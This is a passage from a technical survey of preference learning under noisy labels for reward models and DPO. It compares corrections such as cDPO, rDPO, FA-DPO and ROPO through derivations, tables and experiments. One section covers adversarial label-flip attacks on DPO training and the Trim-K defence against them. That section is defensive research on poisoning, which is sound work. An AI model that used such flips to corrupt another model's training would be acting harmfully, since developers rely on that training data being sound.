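Some bounds instead contain $1-2\eta$ to the first power, because they limit the error for a given number of labels. For example, *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an error bound proportional to $1/((1-2\eta)\sqrt n)$. Solving it for $n$ at a fixed error gives a number of labels proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Theorems that guarantee only "efficient" learning are less informative. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial in $1/(1-2\eta)$, with the highest possible flip rate in place of $\eta$. This definition allows any fixed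 power, and at a flip rate of 0.45 the fourth power of $1/(1-2\eta)$ is 10,000.

Algorithms that run in a reasonable time may need more labels than the minimum. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) studies linear rules when every label is flipped with the same probability and no example lies too close to the boundary. In principle, the number of labels needs to grow only like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error limit. The paper's fast algorithm needs $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 times as many at an error limit of 1%. The paper also proves that two broad families of fast algorithms need $1/\varepsilon^2$, although a fast algorithm outside those families might need fewer.

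All these figures assume that errors occur at random. If an adversary can replace a share of the examples together with their labels, no learner can tolerate a share much larger than the error limit, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). A developer aiming for 5% error could then tolerate only a few per cent of corrupted examples, however many labels were available. Random flips at a rate of 30% only increase the number of labels needed about sixfold.

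### Why close pairs measure gaps best

The second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information of one label. The standard error of a gap estimated from $n$ labels on one pair is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The information falls by a factor of about 38, from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 5, nearly every label favours the better response, and only the frequency of the rare exceptions distinguishes that gap from a gap of 6. The table compares the number of labels needed to order one pair by majority vote with 95% confidence and the number needed to measure its gap with a standard error of 0.2.

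| Reward gap Δ | Information per label | Labels to find the order | Labels to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | about 1,080 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 11 | 127 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 3 | 278 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1 | 3,760 |

Wider reward gaps make the order of responses easier to learn, but very wide gaps leave their size poorly measured, so the best pairs to label depend on the goal. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for neural reward models in which the error in the gap is divided by $p(1-p)$, and they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. They also show that pairing responses to different prompts tends to widen the gaps and so raises the share of correct labels. If gaps are normally distributed, Bradley-Terry labels match the true order 67.5% of the time when the variance is 1 and 84.3% when it is 10. The paper lists these figures against the variance of a single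 response's reward, but they fit the variance of the gap, which is twice as large.

A reward model learns from many pairs together. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ for a linear reward with true parameters $\theta^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

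$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap on the training pairs. The bound does not limit the error in directions in which the two responses in a pair never differ. For example, if both responses in every pair have the same length, the weight on length could be anything.

The constant $C$ depends strongly on the range of the reward. The theorem assumes maximum lengths for the feature and parameter vectors, which together limit the reward gap in any pair. Proofs of this kind treat every pair as if it carried as little information as a pair with the largest allowed gap. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues make the constant explicit in their DPO bound, where the error is inversely proportional to $p(1-p)$ at that gap. Raising the limit from near 0 to 5 therefore multiplies the error bound by 38 and the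 number of labels it requires by about 1,400. Real datasets usually need far fewer labels because they contain many pairs with smaller gaps.

For planning, a large-sample approximation is more useful than the worst-case constant. If most pairs have similar gaps and the linear model is right, the average squared error in the gaps is about

$$\frac{d}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

If a reward model trains only its last layer, with 4,096 inputs, on pairs with gaps of about 1, it needs about 520,000 labels for a typical error of 0.2. A known flip rate of 0.1 raises this to about 890,000. With the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and no flips, the typical error would be about 0.36, or about a third of the gap. Regularisation, which keeps the weights small, can reduce the error if the true reward is simple.

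Fewer labels can suffice when only a few features affect the reward. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error shrinks like $k\log(d/k)/n$ instead of $d/n$. With 50 relevant features out of 4,096, the first rate is about 19 times smaller. The estimator that reaches it has to search every set of 50 features, which is infeasible. A standard alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, comes within a factor of about two in this example if the features are not too strongly correlated. Yao and colleagues hold the reward range and the noise scale fixed, so their rates do not show how many more labels large reward gaps require either.

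A policy can be poor even when the estimated reward gaps on the training pairs are accurate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that, for any number of labels, there are cases in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best policy's. This again happens because some responses are rarely compared. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate makes this shortfall shrink like $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the data cover the responses the best policy would choose.

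### Margin and connectivity

A learned reward orders a pair of responses correctly whenever the error in its estimated reward gap is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues use this fact to separate two influences on accuracy, the margin and the connectivity $\lambda$. The margin is the size of the true gap. The connectivity measures how well the training pairs constrain the rewards of the test responses. It is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their difference on the training pairs to their difference on the test responses. If two functions agree on all the training pairs but disagree on the test responses, the connectivity is zero and more labels of the same kind will not help.

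Their bound combines the two. For any threshold $k$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{\text{constant}\times\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda},$$

where the complexity term reflects the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of labels grows. A low threshold includes more pairs but allows less error on each of them. For a linear reward, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. With a separate score for each response, it is a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

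In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the rewards but spaced them evenly, which enlarged the smallest gaps. This substantially improved accuracy when there were few labels, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. When they varied which responses were compared with each other, accuracy was reliably poor if connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

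One experiment trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and responses labeled by a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

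SHP outperformed the two safety datasets despite smaller gaps, which its higher connectivity could explain. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. The gaps are also learned, so their scale depends partly on label noise and training length.

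The way developers generate pairs affects both margin and connectivity. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model generates $N$ responses, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show for an idealised version that the margin grows in proportion to $N$, while connectivity can shrink exponentially because nearly every comparison involves one of the best responses. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main expense.

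On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The smaller dataset needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses. It saves labelling effort only if a rater can pick the best of 16 responses with less effort than four ordinary comparisons. A knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons to find the best of 16, so 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the larger dataset. The paper states that a tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

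### Deterministic and noisy labels in a scaling experiment

The theory so far concerns accuracy and reward gaps, while *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures how much the final output improves as the number of labels $M$ grows. In place of human raters, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 pairs with one label each. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels, used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and scored the selected responses with the large model.

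In one version of the dataset, the response with the higher score always won. In another, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-scoring response. This share is not a flip rate $\eta$, and these labels fell mostly on close pairs. Normally distributed score gaps with a standard deviation of just under 1 would produce about the same share.

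The best achievable improvement grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$ with both deterministic and noisy labels. For the smallest reward model (0.6 billion parameters), this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes with deterministic labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The exact shape is uncertain, because $\log M$ fitted almost as well with deterministic labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Both $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse.

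When rewards are normally distributed, the theorems give the same upper limit for noisy and deterministic labels. But the guaranteed improvement includes a constant that depends on the amount of noise, so a noisy label may not be as useful as a deterministic one even though both follow the same growth pattern.

Noise harms the final output less because the improvement grows slowly with the number of labels, $M$. If the improvement were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise it by only 40%. If labels were also flipped at a constant rate of 0.336, each would be worth about a ninth of an error-free label. The improvement would then fall by about 9% at 300,000 labels and 19% at 600, so noise matters more in small datasets. The experiment did not include human raters, who may make systematic errors that more labels would not average out.

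### Relabelling pairs or buying new ones

A developer with money for more labels can collect second and third opinions on existing pairs or label new pairs. Majority voting reduces random errors. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong when at least two are:

$$3\eta^2(1-\eta)+\eta^3 = 3\eta^2-2\eta^3.$$

At $\eta = 0.2$, this is 10.4%, and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. But voting also reduces the number of pairs that the budget covers. The cost factor allows a comparison of the two effects, since $n$ labels with an error rate of $\eta$ are worth about $n(1-2\eta)^2$ error-free ones. For a budget of 15,000 labels at a flip rate of 0.2:

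| Labels per pair | Pairs | Error rate after voting | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 20% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 10.4% | 3,140 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 5.8% | 2,350 |

Collecting one label per pair is a better use of the money here than taking the majority of three labels per pair, at every flip rate below one half. New pairs also tend to vary in more directions, which raises connectivity.

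The calculation assumes that pairs are free. If a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, three labels per pair become the better choice at a flip rate of 0.2. A pair could cost this much if each response is a long report or the result of an expensive agent run. Repeated labels are also worth paying for in a test set, where errors hide differences between models, and in the random sample of pairs used to measure the noise.

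Developers who collect several labels per pair should usually train on all of them instead of on the majority, because taking the majority makes the order more certain by exaggerating the strength of the preference. If people prefer $y$ 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.39. A majority of three favours $y$ 89.6% of the time, so a model fitted to the majority labels would estimate a gap of 2.15. With a majority of five, the estimate would rise to 2.79.

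## Correcting the training loss for flipped labels

Random flips shrink the gaps that a reward model or a DPO policy learns. A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss to compensate, but some corrections create a new problem when each pair has only one label.

### How much flips hurt

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* is the source of the most quoted figure, that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can lower the win rate by 30. Drops that large occurred only above 40% noise. The experiment used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts or to answer as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter reward model both supplied the correct labels and scored the results. Liang and colleagues repeat the figure without mentioning that it applies only above 40% noise, as do Xu, Ye and colleagues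 (2026) in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

Flipped labels have hurt larger models less. Liang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. Win rates were 4 to 22 points lower than with the original labels. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% on UltraFeedback and from 63.0% to 49.6% on Reddit summaries.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed 20% of UltraFeedback labels and trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. The model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 25.1%, compared with 32.1% without the added flips. Their method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin collapses when the model's parameters change slightly. GAPO's win rate fell from 35.7% to 27.8% with the added flips, about as large a drop as SimPO's,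 but remained higher than SimPO's.

In *Impact of Preference Noise*, larger KL coefficients, which keep the policy closer to the reference policy, generally did not help with label noise. More dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did significant harm. The flip formula suggests that a larger KL coefficient $\beta$ fails because random flips already shrink every gap, and a larger $\beta$ shrinks the log-ratio gap further.

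### Label smoothing

$\Delta$ denotes the model's gap in favour of the response recorded as preferred. This is the reward gap in a reward model and $\beta h$ in DPO. The ordinary loss is $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and the loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-\Delta)$.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\eta)\,\ell(\Delta) + \eta\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

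If each response is equally likely to be the preferred one before we see the label, the recorded label is correct with probability $1-\eta$. The cDPO loss is then the expected loss on the unknown correct label. Weighting the losses for the two possible labels in this way is called label smoothing.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\eta - \sigma(-\Delta)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\eta$. The loss therefore has its minimum at a finite gap:

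$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratio gap $h$ is about 22. A single smoothed label has the same optimum as nine labels for $y$ and one for $y'$. Smoothing in effect adds a fraction of an opposing label to every comparison, which keeps the gap between any two compared responses finite.

For a pair labelled once, the developer's choice of $\eta$ determines the size of this gap, not the data. The gap would be 4.60 at $\eta = 0.01$ and 1.39 at $\eta = 0.2$. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would give every pair the same gap, however strong the labeller's preference was.

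When annotators grade the strength of their preferences, the target can vary with the grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a method that replaces $1-\eta$ with 0.95 for the strongest stated preference and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for weaker ones, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They consider these probabilities arbitrary and propose instead to learn thresholds that divide the range of gaps into grades. They prove that, without regularisation, their losses also have unbounded solutions if some model places every training pair in its correct grade, so a limit is still needed.

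On a pair with many labels, smoothing makes the estimated gap less accurate. Suppose 90% of people prefer $y$ and errors reverse 10% of labels, so 82% of recorded labels favour $y$. Ordinary DPO fits a gap of 1.52 instead of the true 2.20. With $\eta = 0.1$, cDPO applies the flips a second time instead of removing them, so its target probability is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.82 = 0.756$ and the gap shrinks to 1.13.

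### The unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Let $f(\Delta)$ be the corrected loss when the recorded label agrees with a gap of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ now refers to the correct label, the requirement is

$$(1-\eta)\,f(\Delta) + \eta\,f(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta).$$

The same equation must hold with $-\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$. Solving the two equations gives the loss for robust DPO (rDPO):

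$$f(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(\Delta) - \eta\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\eta}.$$

To verify that this is unbiased, multiply $f(\Delta)$ by $1-\eta$ and $f(-\Delta)$ by $\eta$, then add them:

$$\frac{\big[(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2\big]\ell(\Delta) + \big[-\eta(1-\eta)+\eta(1-\eta)\big]\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\eta} = \ell(\Delta).$$

The coefficient of $\ell(\Delta)$ is 1 because $(1-\eta)^2 - \eta^2 = 1-2\eta$, and the other terms cancel. With many labels on the pair from the previous example, rDPO recovers the true gap of 2.20.

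One label is different. Because $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, both corrections reduce to the ordinary loss plus a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(\Delta) + \eta\,\Delta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,\Delta.$$

cDPO penalises large gaps, and rDPO rewards them. At $\eta = 0.1$, each extra unit of gap lowers the rDPO loss by at least 0.125, so the loss has no minimum and falls without limit as $h$ grows. The table shows how strongly one label pushes $\beta h$ upwards, which is minus the derivative of the loss, for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The push on $h$ itself is a tenth of each figure.

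| Log-ratio gap h | βh | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | −0.100 | 0.125 |

Under rDPO the push never falls below 0.125, so an unopposed gap grows in proportion to training time rather than logarithmically, as it does under DPO. In the idealised run described earlier, the gap at a training time of 1,000 is 6.9 under DPO and would be about 127 under rDPO.

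Unbiasedness does not prevent this, because it holds on average over the labels a pair might have received. If the one recorded label is wrong, rDPO trains the model toward the wrong response more strongly than DPO does, and correct labels on other pairs have to outweigh the mistake. They can do so through shared parameters, but not on separable data, where the rDPO loss has no minimum either.

### The error bound and the experiments

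The published guarantee for rDPO excludes runaway gaps by assumption. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues limit the length of the parameter vector to $B$. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, apart from normalisation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I} \le \frac{C}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\eta)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C' B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

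When $\lambda = 0$, the left side is the root-mean-square error in $h$ on the training pairs. As before, $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest gap that the assumptions allow. The term with $\lambda$ is needed only if the training pairs do not vary in some direction. For neural policies, the bound has another term that does not vanish as the number of labels grows.

In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. The researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training and reversed each label with probability 0.4. They trained policies directly and also trained reward models for PPO. The table gives the average sentiment score out of 1.

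| Loss | Direct training of the policy | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The flip formula predicts the middle column. The classifier always prefers the same response, so with 40% flips, 60% of labels on a typical comparison would favour that response. At $\beta = 0.1$ that gives $h \approx 4.1$ for DPO and 0.8 for cDPO, while rDPO has no finite target. The test measured only sentiment, so it did not penalize moving far from the reference policy. Some of rDPO's advantage might disappear if the other methods used a smaller $\beta$. However, smoothing improved the reward model, which this explanation does not predict.

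Training lasted 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes over the data. Runaway gaps had little time to develop, so the result does not show that longer rDPO training is safe.

In a second experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried assumed flip rates $\eta$ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best for rDPO. They measured how much each method improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, relative to the model before preference training. With Llama-2-7B, the reported improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 Large, it was 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, in the same order. They selected $\eta$ for rDPO and reused it for cDPO, so cDPO might have done better with its own rate.

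Liang and colleagues found smaller benefits. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO by 0.6 points on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and by 10.8 points on Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B. Without added flips, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. Their cDPO scores are hard to interpret because the formula printed in the paper gives the larger weight to the reversed label.

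### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours $y$ and the developer assumes a flip rate of $\hat\eta$. The rDPO loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{q-\hat\eta}{1-2\hat\eta},$$

if the right side lies strictly between 0 and 1. The next table takes a pair on which 90% of people prefer $y$ and the true flip rate is 0.2, so $q = 0.74$. The true gap is 2.20.

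| Assumed flip rate | Gap fitted by rDPO | Gap fitted by cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | none, the loss falls without limit | 0.39 |

With rDPO, underestimating the flip rate is much safer than overestimating it. An underestimate leaves part of the shrinkage uncorrected, but the result is still closer to the truth than ordinary DPO's. Overestimating exaggerates the gap and can remove the minimum altogether. The margin for overestimating is even smaller when preferences are clear. If 99% of people prefer $y$, any assumed rate above about 0.206 removes the minimum. A developer who has measured $\eta$ on a small sample should therefore choose a value near the lower end of the interval.

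Liang and colleagues state that rDPO tolerates noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right. This is true of the size of the gaps but not of their order, because the fitted probability is above one half whenever $q$ is, for every assumed rate below one half. They also note that cDPO meets their definition of noise tolerance at $\eta = 0.5$, but at that value it sets every gap to zero, so the model learns no preferences.

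Near one half, rDPO becomes unstable even if the assumed rate is correct. At $\eta = 0.1$ the recorded label has a weight of 1.125 and the reversed one a weight of −0.125. At 0.45 the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, and at 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5. Training then depends on small differences between large numbers. For one pair, random flips give the loss a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}{1-2\eta}\,|\Delta|,$$

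which is $0.375\,|\Delta|$ at $\eta = 0.1$ and about $5\,|\Delta|$ at 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by $1-2\eta$ keeps its variance bounded without moving the minimum. That also shrinks the useful part of the loss by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### When some pairs attract more errors

Labellers probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses, which a single flip rate cannot capture. Xu and colleagues' method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each pair its own flip rate $\eta_x$ and uses the likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model with flips:

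$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[\eta_x + (1-2\eta_x)\,\sigma(\Delta)\big].$$

For a flip rate between 0 and one half, this loss never falls below $-\log(1-\eta_x)$, whereas rDPO's loss decreases without limit as the gap grows. Labels that contradict a confident model have little effect. At $\eta_x = 0.1$ and $\Delta = -5$, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude 0.05, compared with 0.99 for DPO. A model that is confidently wrong early in training may therefore learn little from the labels that could correct it. On a pair labelled once, there is still no finite gap that minimises the loss, although an unopposed gap grows only logarithmically during training.

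A developer can also use this loss with one flip rate for all pairs. With the correct flip rate and enough labels, its minimum is at the true gap. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this version because its average over flips differs from the ordinary loss, but the location of the minimum matters more than the value of the loss.

FA-DPO estimates $\eta_x$ by logistic regression on features of the pair:

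- the average length of the responses and the difference between their lengths,
- the average log-probability the policy gives them and the difference,
- the average implicit reward and the difference.

The method alternates between updating this error model and updating the policy. If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, training follows the reversed label.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's loss has the correct minimum if the flip rates are correct, and that the error model converges if the policy's preference probabilities are correct. Neither theorem shows that the two will converge to the correct values when trained together, and the labels alone cannot rule out a solution in which errors and preferences are swapped. The error model's initialization matters in practice. On one dataset with 20% flips, accuracy was 77% to 85% without a warm-up phase and 97% to 99% with one.

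The main experiment trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback after reversing the labels that a simulated error model marked as most likely to be wrong. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the trained model ordered correctly.

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

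At 40%, rDPO did worse than making no correction. Its formula assumes that every label has the same chance of being right, but here the errors formed a consistent pattern that a model could learn. Similarly, when Cho and colleagues reversed labels according to response length, Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, ordered fewer test pairs correctly than DPO once at least 20% of labels were wrong.

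The simulation favoured FA-DPO because the simulated errors came from the same kind of logistic model that the method fits. Xu and colleagues restricted FA-DPO to length features to make the test harder, but its predicted flip probabilities still had a correlation of 0.94 with the simulated ones. Human mistakes may depend on things that none of the features measure, such as a false claim that sounds plausible.

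### Discounting labels the model disputes

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, doesn't need the flip rate. It adds a term equal to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, the probability the model gives to the opposite label. Its values on the two possible labels always sum to 1, so, as noted earlier for such losses, random flips below a rate of one half do not move its minimum. At the recommended setting, the full loss is

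$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} \approx 0.25\,\ell(\Delta) + 3.48\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

A label's influence is 1.00 at $\Delta = 0$ but only 0.27 at $\Delta = -5$, compared with 0.99 for DPO at $\Delta = -5$. A label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction therefore has limited influence.

ROPO gains this tolerance by giving up information about preference strength. The added term's average is lowest when the model assigns the more popular response a probability of 1, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. On the pair with a true gap of 2.20 and a 10% flip rate, the combined loss fits a gap of 3.98. This overestimate may do little harm if only the order of the responses matters, but it would cause RLHF and DPO with a KL penalty to move the policy too far.

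After each round of training, ROPO removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each removed prompt, it generates three new responses, compares them with the originals and adds the comparison with the lowest loss, always treating the original as better. In a test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the removed pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% when the researchers ranked pairs by DPO loss. The other 40% were correctly labeled but had high loss. Removing them takes away some of the opposing labels that keep reward gaps finite.

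With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's win rates were higher than DPO's in every combination of model and dataset, for example 87.7% to 82.7% on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in their breakdown of that 5-point difference, the new loss added 3.7 points, filtering added 1.7, and the new responses subtracted 0.4.

On Reddit summaries with Mistral-7B, ROPO led by 16 points even without added flips. The researchers take this as evidence that the original labels were already noisy. The lead could also come from the new training pairs, which teach the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own.

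### Flips chosen to do harm

A dishonest labeller or an intruder could flip the labels whose reversal would mislead training most. Averaging does not remove such errors, so Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design a defence against any set of at most $K$ flips.

It relies on the fact that flipping a pair's label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by the same amount throughout training if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,v$ with the original label and $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta)\,v$ with the reversed one. These differ by $\beta v$, because $\sigma(\Delta)+\sigma(-\Delta) = 1$. The defender can therefore calculate the possible damage from each pair, $\beta\|v\|$,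 before training and without knowing whether its label is correct.

Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weights. If $N$ pairs were present at the start and $\delta$ is the highest remaining score, flips among the pairs that Trim-K keeps can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}.$$

Removing correct pairs adds a second error, even if nobody has tampered with the data. This error can be substantial because pairs with very different features also provide the most information about the reward.

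Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on the original labels, so lower is better. When the flips were on the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. Trimming helped much less when the flips were chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target. It reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when both methods used the same extra regularisation.

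The defender must supply an upper limit, $K$, on the number of flips. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards useful data. The guarantee also doesn't cover training all the layers of a language model.

### Choosing a correction

| Method | What the developer must know | Effect on a pair labelled once | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | A rough flip rate | Stops at a finite gap | A flexible model and one label per pair |
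| rDPO | A measured flip rate, erring low | Gap grows in proportion to training time | Random errors and labels that constrain every gap |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict mistakes | Gap usually grows slowly | Errors that depend on length or difficulty |
| ROPO | The share of pairs to remove | Gap grows slowly, or the pair is removed | An unknown flip rate, when order matters more than strength |
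| Trim-K | An upper limit on the number of flips | Removes the pair or treats it as DPO does | Suspected tampering and a model with fixed features |

For a typical dataset with one label per pair, cDPO is the safest of these corrections, although it does not recover the true gaps. Its two settings, $\eta$ and $\beta$, then have much the same effect. An assumed flip rate of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a target of $h \approx 22$, and so does a rate of 0.25 with $\beta = 0.05$. The developer should choose them together, based on how far the policy should move.

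If the developer needs accurate gaps and has repeated labels, the likelihood with a single flip rate is a good alternative to rDPO. The two losses have the same minimum when one exists, but the likelihood does less damage when the assumed rate is too high. On separable data, neither loss has a finite optimum, so the developer has to limit the gaps another way.

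## Keeping the policy close to its starting point when labels never conflict

The KL coefficient $\beta$ should control how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. But when labels never conflict, DPO keeps moving the policy for as long as training lasts, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues explained why and proposed a loss that avoids the problem.

### Why the KL penalty stops working

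Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, so the true preference probability is exactly 1. The sigmoid reaches 1 only when the reward gap $\Delta$ is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. This factor is infinite whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 1,000, so the policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero.

The KL penalty weakens well before preferences become fully deterministic. Azar and colleagues show that, under Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Raising a preference rate from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Both gains therefore offset the same increase in the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

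Small samples cause the same problem even when preferences are moderate. If 80% of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, the correct log-ratio gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is $(\log 4)/0.1 \approx 13.9$. But a pair labelled once shows 100% agreement, so DPO keeps widening the gap past this value. One time in five, the single label favours $y'$, and DPO then widens the gap without limit in favour of the response that most people like less.

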